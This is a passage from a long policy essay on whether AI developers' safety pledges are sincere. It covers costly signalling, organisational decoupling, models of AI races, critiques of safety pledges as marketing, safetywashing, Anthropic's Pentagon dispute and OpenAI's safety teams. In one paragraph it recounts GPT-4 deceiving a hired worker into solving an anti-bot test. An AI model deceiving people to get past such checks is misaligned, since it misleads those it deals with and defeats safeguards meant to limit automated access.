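*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* distinguishes sunk costs, which the sender pays immediately and cannot recover, from tied hands, which cost the sender something later if it breaks its word. Spending on a safety team is a sunk cost. Sincere and insincere companies spend the same amount, although a sincere company also gets research it wants. Tying its hands costs a sincere company less because it expects to keep its promise, while an insincere company expects either to lose business by keeping the promise or to pay a penalty for breaking it.

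CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts public commitments to test AI models among the ways a sender can tie its hands. This works only if somebody is likely to notice a broken promise and penalise the company for it. Otherwise, the commitment is cheap talk. OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge was ambiguous, so it tied the company's hands only loosely.

Reputation can sometimes make a pledge credible without an upfront sacrifice. A frontier developer goes back to the same customers and regulators with every model, whereas Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. The developer will have more reason to be honest if those customers and regulators remember its last promise and it expects to need their trust later.

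A signal also need not do any good in itself. In Spence's example, education shows employers who is more productive but makes nobody more productive, and raising the requirement wastes money without sorting people any better. Similarly, an expensive audit could prove that a company is sincere without making its models safer. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that regulators should look for signals closely tied to robust assurances of good behaviour. A commitment that restricts what a company may release fits that description better than a large donation, even if both cost the same.

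### How a sincere policy can stay on paper

Even if the company's leaders are sincere, their policy still has to reach the people who train and release models. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, positions, goals and policies) from its daily work. They argued that organisations often adopt a structure because laws, professions and public opinion treat it as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the structure works. They gave the example of organisations adding safety programmes and specialists as safety became a public issue.

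These structures can get in the way of the work. An organisation that enforces every rule may slow itself down, but one that openly drops the rules loses support. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure without making daily work follow it. Managers delegate to professionals and do not closely monitor their work. They also keep goals vague, try to minimise inspections and avoid collecting data on results. A hospital, for example, may report how many patients it treated rather than how many it cured. As a result, organisations in the same industry can have very similar structures but quite different practices.

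Meyer and Rowan expected this most where results are hard to judge, as in schools and research units. A car maker can do this less easily because customers and governments can inspect each car. AI safety work includes both kinds of case. Outsiders can test whether a filter blocks dangerous requests, but it is much harder to tell whether a research team has lowered the chance of losing control of a future system.

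They also insisted that decoupling is not necessarily fraud. People usually act in good faith, and many work hard out of public view to keep the organisation running. For example, a chief executive could sincerely approve a safety framework, and managers with a launch date could really believe that a shortened test satisfies it.

American employment law is a well-studied example. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but did not clearly define discrimination. *Organizations and Law*, from Talking About Organizations, describes a 1992 article in which the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that such ambiguity left employers to define and measure their own compliance. This allows symbolic compliance, in which an employer points to an office or a written procedure as proof that it obeys the law, even if its hiring and promotion stay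 the same.

In *The Strength of a Weak State*, Dobbin and Sutton studied when 279 organisations created new departments. They found that changes in federal law on equal opportunity, workplace safety and benefits prompted organisations to set up antidiscrimination, safety and benefits departments, along with personnel departments, to manage compliance. The existence of a department doesn't show whether discrimination or injuries fell. Crediting the department to the company's values is also risky, because the company may have created it in response to the law. The same caution applies to AI companies' safety teams, especially those set up after governments took an interest.

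Companies' advertised values raise a similar problem. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2014), a summary by the economists Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, reports that 85 percent of companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms had a website section on corporate culture. Innovation was among the advertised values at 80 percent of the companies, and integrity and respect at 70 percent. The economists found no significant correlation between how often or prominently a company advertised these values and how well it performed.

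Employees' views of their managers were more informative. *The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) found that companies performed better when employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical, and that publicly traded companies were less able to sustain integrity. The survey answers, from 2007 to 2011, covered whether managers' actions matched their words and whether managers were honest and ethical, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

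This evidence concerns financial performance, not whether values change decisions. Successful companies may also find it easier to treat employees well, so the trust may not have caused the success. An early draft titled *The Value of Corporate Values* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011) reported a more relevant finding, that companies' advertised values were uncorrelated with the values their employees, and even their managers, shared. An outsider will probably learn more about a company's values from its staff than from its website.

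### How competition can defeat a sincere mission

A company can be sincere, have a policy that its staff follow, and still end up taking more risk than it would like. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen, using a simple model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

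The simplest version has n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose they have all chosen the same safety level s and one of them considers cutting its own by a small amount ε:

1. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
3. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n.

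Gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is greater than 1, every team chooses full safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each chooses a safety level of one half, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, safety falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

These teams all sincerely want to avoid a disaster, and each would choose full safety if it had no rivals. They cut safety because some of the benefit of being careful is lost if a rival wins. A mission can make this worse. A company that enters the race because it thinks the outcome depends on who builds superintelligence will probably mind losing more than a company that only wants a share of the market, which in the model means higher enmity. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing and help another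 developer in some circumstances has the opposite effect, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

Their most surprising result was that information can increase the danger. These are the chances of disaster at full enmity, calculated from their formulas:

| Teams and maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's capability |
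|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A higher μ makes capability matter more, so a team gains less by cutting safety. But when everyone knows the scores, a leader with a close rival still has a strong reason to take risks.

The model assumes that teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. It also assumes that the team with the best score always wins, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Safety always slows a team down in the model, although in reality customers may prefer a reliable AI model. Because of these simplifications, the risk levels in the table are not forecasts for real companies.

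Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. They modelled states, but the reasoning carries over to companies. In their model, a lead only improves a team's odds, by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.5, a team wins 62 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and more than 99 percent of the time if it is 10. When capabilities are public, teams compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In races where luck matters a good deal, sharing capabilities therefore makes the race safer, contrary to the earlier warning.

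*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by modelling companies that react to each other. It begins with the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if all their competitors paused too. In the model, two firms keep advancing until they decide to stop, and they cannot restart. Further progress raises profits but also the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built.

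A firm will continue development for another month if doing so would raise its future profits by 3 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of disaster. Once the risk matches the gain, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If both firms are rational, know this about each other and can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because each knows that the other would see it stop and would then have no reason to continue alone.

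The agreement breaks down if firms learn too late that a rival has stopped. Racing until disaster can then become an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by stopping alone. Fudenberg and Koh use a simplified version of the model to study trust. In that version, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks it fairly likely that its rival would never stop. With more trust, stopping immediately can also be an equilibrium. Even in that outcome, firms weigh disaster only by its effect on their own profits.

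AI developers cannot see everything their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a delay between a firm's internal progress and when others can observe it, to reflect the gap between AI companies' private and public models. A company that pauses in secret may work more safely, but its pause cannot persuade a rival to pause. Competitors are therefore another audience for costly signals, and a commitment that convinces them could change what they do even if the public never hears of it.

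A public safety warning can also encourage rivals to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Such evidence is more likely if the laboratory has also reached a technical milestone. A competitor that hears the warning learns that the technology is more dangerous, but also that the laboratory has probably made progress. If the competitor can still catch up, it may work faster. A sincere company could therefore have a good reason to keep a warning private, so silence does not prove that a company is insincere.

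*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour affected how much risk the player took. The race was short, the risks fell only on the player who took them, and these findings came from exploratory analysis, not preregistered predictions. They fit the idea that a company's restraint depends on whether it is ahead, but they are weak evidence about what a real developer would do.

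### Five questions for judging a decision

A costly pledge can show that a company is sincere, but decoupling and competition can still prevent it from acting differently. Judging whether the mission mattered to a particular decision requires asking what a company without that mission would have done. Nobody can observe that company, so this counterfactual test must rely on indirect evidence. Suppose a developer postpones a model by two months and says its safety framework required the delay. Five questions help test that explanation.

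1. **Was the rule written beforehand?** If the framework already required a delay after this test result, the company did not invent the rule to explain a delay it wanted for other reasons. It is worth checking whether the company edited the rule shortly before the decision. A missing rule counts for less if the danger was new, since a sincere company cannot anticipate everything.

2. **Was the decision costly?** Two months may cost a great deal if a competitor is about to release a similar model, and almost nothing if the company lacks the computing power to serve customers anyway. As in Spence's model, the cost has to be one that an insincere company would have refused to pay. A large loss that the company could not avoid proves little.

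3. **Would a purely commercial company have done the same?** An unreliable model can drive away customers, so ordinary self-interest explains many delays. Suppose a company with a real safety mission would delay 90 percent of the time in this situation, and a purely commercial one 80 percent of the time. An observer who began at 50 percent should move only to 53 percent. If the figures were 60 and 10 percent, the observer should move to 86 percent. What competitors did in the same months is a useful guide, but an imperfect one, because one company's restraint may have influenced the others.

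4. **Did law, an incident or publicity force it?** A company that delays after a regulator's order or a damaging news story may only be responding to pressure, much as employers created new departments after the law changed. The order of events matters here. If the company had decided before the pressure began, its own policy becomes a better explanation. A company may also have campaigned for the law that later restrained it, in which case its mission could have had its effect earlier.

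5. **Can outsiders see that it happened?** Without dated documents, outside testers or testimony from staff, the public has only the company's word for the delay and the reason for it. Some secrecy is reasonable, for instance when details would help someone build a weapon or tell a rival how far the company has got. The company could still let an auditor see the evidence in confidence. The hardest decisions to observe are those in which a company never starts a training run at all, because there may be no product, test result or announcement to examine.

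The third question is about the counterfactual, and the other four help to answer it. Counting the favourable answers would be misleading, because a delay can be costly, visible and required by a rule written years earlier, and still be what any company would have done to avoid a lawsuit.

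## The argument that the pledges are marketing

Critics often describe AI companies' talk of superintelligence as marketing, but they mean different things by it. Some think a company's warnings about its product advertise the product's power. Others think the danger is real and that safety teams make a reckless race look responsible. A third group thinks companies frighten lawmakers into passing rules that hurt smaller rivals. Writers often combine these charges. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, for instance, Bode accuses executives of overstating what their software can do and of scaring lawmakers into adopting rules that the companies would get to write. The charges need separate treatment because they rely on different premises, some of which contradict each other.

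### Fear as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's hype but presents its promises as threats. He aimed it mainly at technology's critics. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode that drew on his essay, applied it to the companies, saying that people tell stories of ruin "when they're selling something".

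In 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they objected that the letter relied on OpenAI's own account of what GPT-4 could do, and so helped AI companies look like "creators of otherworldly tools". They added that fear of misuse gives companies an excuse for secrecy.

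In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call extinction talk posturing that distracts regulators from wrongful arrests, wage theft and housing discrimination. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from their 2025 book, argues that comparing software to the human brain inspires awe, which companies then turn into investment.

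Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who warns that a product could end the world implies that the product, or its successor, is enormously powerful.
2. The product is nowhere near that powerful.
3. Investors, journalists and regulators believe the implied claim, and the company gains.
4. So warnings about superintelligence, and pledges to make it safe, work as false advertising.

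People readily accept that a warning implies power. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives an example from the system card for GPT-4. OpenAI described the model tricking a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others then retold the story to large audiences. Quanta Magazine suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission is more damaging to OpenAI than the alarming result, because an honest company would also publish such results but would have every reason to mention the human help.

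The claim that the products are weak is harder to defend now than in early 2024, when Bender and Hanna compared large language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls". The leading models now do original mathematics and complete long software projects. Bender's view is largely unchanged. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she says companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

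Kapoor's current position is milder and easier to defend. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, he describes AI as "normal technology", rejecting both the claim that superintelligence is imminent and the view that AI is a fad. He expects companies and workers to adopt it slowly and unevenly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that this idea is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The warnings exaggerate a real technology if Kapoor is right. If he is wrong, they may still help sell the product, but they don't deceive anyone, and the only remaining complaint is about their tone.

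Researchers have tested Bender and Hanna's separate claim about distraction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their larger concern. Legislators may be different, since a committee that holds a hearing on extinction has less time for one on housing.

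The timing also weakens the argument. Altman gave his warning about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched and years before it had anything to sell. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* thinks that ideas about alignment played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and regrets that they did. So in at least some cases the belief came before the products. That doesn't explain why companies keep voicing it now that they have customers. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls this "doom trolling" and says they could stop. He wants them to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, who explain the benefits, justify the costs and promise not to cause a disaster.

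### Safety teams as cover for a race

People who want the race to stop make nearly the opposite complaint. In July 2023, the month OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued in The Information that the company should pause instead. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that people worried about extinction had been "far too placated" by the big companies' safety teams and should push for a moratorium.

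Their reasoning needs no dishonesty at the company:

1. Nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so building it now is unacceptably dangerous.
2. A safety team makes the company look responsible, which brings in recruits and money and weakens the pressure to stop.
3. The team's work does not reduce the danger by enough to make up for this.
4. So the team makes a catastrophe more likely, even if everyone on it is sincere.

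Many of these critics use the word "safetywashing". Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing* by analogy with greenwashing, which he illustrated with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in California. Chevron spends little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them. Scholl's AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The word may be older, since one reader remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

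*Beware safety-washing* defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. A company can pick whichever approach to safety suits it, or use the word "safety" for other things the public wants, such as unbiased answers. It can also start a safety team and publicize it without giving it much power. Ren and colleagues (2024, listed under Gwern's *'AI safety' tag*) later found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise along with general capability, so a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

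Outsiders can partly check how much power a team has. *How Can We Know If You Are Serious?* examines an ethics council that Google set up in 2019. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and give advice that Google's research teams were free to ignore. The paper attributes the council's weakness to its place in the organisation, not to its members. Elsayed (2026) uses a similar test in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, counting an ethics pledge as "trustwashing" when no policy, board or audit backs it.

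Another commenter on the forum essay pointed out a weakness in the analogy with greenwashing. A company's carbon emissions can be measured, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI developer is. The commenter feared that people would use "safetywashing" as a "bludgeon" against anyone whose approach to safety they disliked. For example, a researcher who finds the arguments about extinction flimsy might work on reducing biased or harmful answers instead. That researcher believes the work makes AI safer, so it would be odd to call it safetywashing. The essay's author accepted much of this and favoured more specific terms, such as "existential safety".

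Evidence about companies can't settle whether the danger of AI justifies stopping. The claim that safety teams weaken the pressure to stop is easier to examine, and it seems only half right, because a safety team can make warnings about AI more credible as well as making the company look more respectable. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who still works there, agreed publicly that AI could kill humanity and put the odds at over 10 percent within a decade. Members of Congress from both parties then called for new rules.

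The premise about the value of the team's work depends on what would happen without the team. If the company would have built the same models anyway, closing the team only removes some safety research. If cautious engineers join because of the team, closing it might slow the company down. The critics' argument is probably strongest where a company has advertised a team and then denied it the resources it needed, as OpenAI's Superalignment pledge suggests can happen.

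### Warnings as a way to shut out rivals

The charge of regulatory capture comes from people who want less regulation. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

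Sacks was answering an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, quotes Clark as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark had also described AI as "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, and wanted companies to be open about what they were building. Spelled out, Sacks's accusation needs these steps:

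1. Warnings like Clark's lead legislators to regulate AI.
2. Anthropic can afford to comply with the rules, and start-ups cannot.
3. Anthropic issues the warnings to gain that advantage.
4. So the warnings are a strategy for shutting out competitors.

Events have supported the first step of the argument. Axios counted 142 million views on X for the Anthropic researcher's warning in September 2026, and even Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China in the AI race, said afterwards that guardrails were needed. But the proposals were hardly what a large incumbent would want. Representative Ted Lieu wanted a kill switch for AI. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, which would hurt Anthropic more than almost any start-up.

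Whether compliance burdens small companies most depends on the law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Anthropic supported, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but excludes most start-ups. Sacks's description would fit a licensing scheme with high fixed costs for every company much better.

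The remaining question is motive. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei also rejected the charge and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. These responses don't settle the question, since companies deny such charges whether or not they are true. Sacks also has his own interests as a venture capitalist.

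A sincere company that would lose too much by slowing down alone would also want rules that bind its rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* gives this as the charitable reading of the warnings. Lobbying for regulation is therefore weak evidence of motive. A company's support for, or opposition to, rules that burden it at least as much as its competitors is more informative.

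Some critics make this argument in a way that can't be tested. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. A response published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats this and other corporate announcements as a way of manufacturing public trust. If warnings, reassurances and calls for a pause all count as proof of the same scheme, no statement could count as evidence against it. *The Psychology of AI Doom* lists several motives for spreading fear about AI but concedes that any one person's motives are hard to guess, which is a good reason to argue about a policy's effects instead.

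### Where the critics contradict one another

| | Fear as advertising | Safety teams as cover | Shutting out rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the extinction danger real? | No, or greatly exaggerated | Yes | Exaggerated |
| What happens to pressure for regulation? | It goes to the wrong problems | It weakens | It grows |
| What should governments do? | Regulate present harms | Stop or pause the race | Regulate less |

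The 2023 pause letter illustrates the first disagreement. People who feared superintelligence asked for a halt, and Narayanan and Kapoor told them they were advertising the companies for free. Bender and Hanna have said much the same of the whole debate. KQED, which interviewed them, summarises their view by calling AI's boosters and doomers "flip sides of the same coin". Anyone who believes in the danger will think that Bender and Hanna are the ones helping the companies, by telling the public not to worry.

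The critics disagree about regulation less than they seem to, because they have different statements in mind. A warning about extinction alarms legislators, while an announcement about a well-staffed safety team tends to calm them. A company that issues both might get the attention without the restrictions, but this would take some luck, and by September 2026 the companies seemed to be failing at it. Axios described them as in "full panic" about public opinion and afraid of losing control of the politics altogether.

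A company can sincerely believe a pledge and also use it as marketing. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned that developers who give software humanlike qualities "risk letting their own marketing hype color their perceptions", so people can come to believe what they first said to sell something. They can also believe a claim first and then use it to sell. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, doubts that superintelligence is coming but blames the eccentric way a few companies pursue it. That criticism would make little sense if the companies were only pretending.

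OpenAI's shift from "AGI" to "superintelligence" shows how hard it is to separate marketing from sincere belief. Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era*, an investor's account of how companies tell their stories, points out that some of Microsoft's rights under its 2019 partnership with OpenAI could change once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. The term's vagueness had been useful in marketing but became a problem in the contract. "Superintelligence" avoided that problem and gave the company a more distant goal. Altman may have chosen the word for these reasons, because he thought AGI was nearly finished, or both.

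### What investors and recruits respond to

The best evidence that a safety pledge attracts money is Safe Superintelligence, which promises to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion in 2024, within months of its founding, according to a Reuters article by Cai and colleagues that Gwern lists. Reuters put its valuation at about $5 billion. By April 2025, the Financial Times was reporting a valuation of $32 billion, though the company still had no product.

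Safe Superintelligence also had Ilya Sutskever, though, one of the most admired researchers in the field. Famous founders raise large sums with or without such a pledge. Bender and Hanna mention Inflection, the young chatbot company of Mustafa Suleyman and Reid Hoffman, which took part in a $1.3 billion funding round. We can't know how much Sutskever would have raised without the word "safe", so his company's valuation shows little more than that the pledge did not put investors off.

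Anthropic's early funding is slightly better evidence. Bender and Hanna note that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, led a $580 million investment in the company. He was also funding AI safety research at the time, so Anthropic's mission very likely helped attract the money. But he already shared the company's worry, rather than being won over by a frightening forecast.

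Investment in AI companies generally grew alongside the hype, so it is hard to say which caused which. Bender and Hanna report that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of what they invested. Vinsel argues in *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that technology bubbles always depend on stories that overestimate what a new system can do. Fortune reported in March 2025 that many researchers saw the companies' forecasts of superhuman AI as "marketing spin" that helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. In these accounts, promises of enormous power are the main draw for investors, and it is unclear how much fear adds.

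The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported that the two companies strengthened their warnings in June 2026 while preparing to go public, and that critics called this a calculated appeal to investors. Anthropic, then worth $965 billion, suggested a worldwide slowdown days after filing confidentially for its listing, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Each company hoped to use the money from its share offering to build superintelligence faster than the other, according to DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026).

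The timing is suspicious, but there are signs that warnings of catastrophe were bad for the companies' public offerings. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) claims, on second-hand evidence, that the companies' bankers wanted the message toned down. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) pointed to the government's power to shut the company down. Warnings of catastrophe give a government more reason to use that power.

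Studies of "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI, have firmer numbers, though they address a different question. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compared what Chinese listed companies said about AI from 2018 to mid-2025 with what they invested in it. Short-term institutional investors bought in response to the rhetoric, while long-term institutions sold. The market's response rose at first, then reversed after six to twelve months. If safety talk works the same way, it could attract short-term investors but drive away long-term ones. But investors can check claims about AI use against spending and patents, and they have nothing as solid for checking safety claims.

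Evidence about recruits is anecdotal. Amodei's story about telling new employees to explain their choice to other companies implies that responsible practices attract staff. Akash writes in *Akash's Shortform* that many people who enter AI safety hope to work at one of the big developers one day, for the influence, salary and prestige, and that this gives them a reason not to criticise those developers in public. Scholl adds that people often conclude that making models more capable will somehow help safety, just because a company's leaders give "lip service" to safety. These writers know the community well, but none measured how many recruits would have gone elsewhere without a safety pledge.

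### What experiments show about trust

*Ethics and Illusions* describes the experiment closest to a safety pledge, a laboratory market in which sellers knew more than buyers about what was being sold and published a report before an auction. Signing an ethical statement did not reduce sellers' misreporting, but buyers trusted those who signed significantly more, and the terms of trade often shifted in the sellers' favour. Buyers consistently failed to correct for the bias, although theory suggests that they should discount a statement any seller can sign.

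This is the strongest evidence for the critics in the literature, although it does not involve AI. Buyers in an experiment also have little time to learn who lies, whereas an AI developer has a reputation to protect.

A survey experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is closer in subject. It asked people to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its most advanced model had subjective experience. One group heard that the company had safeguards, another heard that it had none, and a control group heard nothing about them. Among 768 members of the public, support for the project was as follows:

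| What people heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 42% | 34% |
| The company has safeguards | 48% | 30% |
| The company has no safeguards | 21% | 60% |

Mentioning safeguards raised support by about seven points, which could be chance in groups of roughly 250, while saying there were none halved it. People seem to assume that a serious company has some safeguards, so a company gains little support by announcing them and loses much more by admitting it has none. The question was about machine consciousness, so applying the result to safety teams is a stretch, but if it does carry over, it would help explain why nearly every large developer has such a team.

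Wording alone may matter less than companies and critics suppose. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether reading humanlike rather than plain descriptions of AI systems changed people's views on, among other things, whether humans risk losing control over AI and whether safety testing works. The immediate effects were modest.

Mentioning AI can even put customers off. Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes experiments in which more than 1,000 American adults read descriptions of products such as smart televisions. The descriptions differed only in whether they mentioned AI. When they did, people trusted the products less and were less willing to buy them. *How to Disclose?* (2026) found something similar in crowdfunding, where campaigns that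 disclosed their use of AI raised less money. It also examined whether backers suspected AI washing or thought less of the creators' skill.

None of these experiments tested whether an extinction warning makes a product look more capable, which is the claim the advertising argument most depends on. Amodei doesn't think cheerful messages are working. In August 2026, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he said that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and that only "actually curing cancer" would win back their trust.

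### When a stance costs money

The Next Web says that publishing safety research and calling for international coordination "costs nothing", and that a company's real commitments lie in its share offerings and product launches. The research does cost something, but the general point is fair, so cases where a company loses business over its principles deserve a closer look.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case so far. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court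 to rehear its Pentagon case*.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, that an appeals court had upheld the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

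Anthropic kept the limits and went to court, although it could have dropped them and kept its customer. This suggests that it wanted to do more than look principled. It is also evidence against Sacks's theory, since a company that hopes to profit from friendly regulation would not normally choose to fight the federal government.

Anthropic may have refused for commercial reasons, having judged that its staff and other customers would punish it for giving in. It may also have expected to lose a contract but not foreseen the designation, and a company's sincerity is better judged by what it expected to lose than by what it actually lost. Still, it did not back down once the consequences were clear, though a purely commercial company would have been strongly tempted to.

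The limits concern what a customer may do with a finished model and would not have stopped Anthropic from training a more powerful one. The dispute is therefore better evidence that the company has principles than that it would slow development to keep to them. The court's reasoning may matter more for safety in the long run. If a developer's continuing influence over its models counts as a security risk, a company could lose government business just for keeping the power to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model.

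## How safety teams were created, resourced and dissolved

A developer that keeps the power to restrict its models also needs people with the time, compute and standing to say when it should. OpenAI has the fullest public record of creating and closing teams for this purpose. Since 2023 it has had four named teams working on the long-term or catastrophic risks of AI. It has closed three and denies a report that it closed the fourth.

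| Team | Dates | Leaders | Size | What OpenAI did with the staff or the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | About 25 at the end | Moved the researchers into its wider research organisation |
| AGI Readiness | Ended October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Not known | Put the economists under its chief economist and spread the rest among other teams |
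| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Six or seven | Moved them to other teams and called it routine restructuring |
| Preparedness | October 2023 to July 2026, or still open | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Not known | Divided the work by subject among senior staff |

### Superalignment

Leike wrote at the time that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the Superalignment team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Its four-year goal, promised compute and joint leadership by an OpenAI co-founder were new. Other staff remained responsible for the safety of current products such as ChatGPT.

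Having a co-founder in charge mattered a great deal. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said that Sutskever had no part in directing it after that November and that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about compute.

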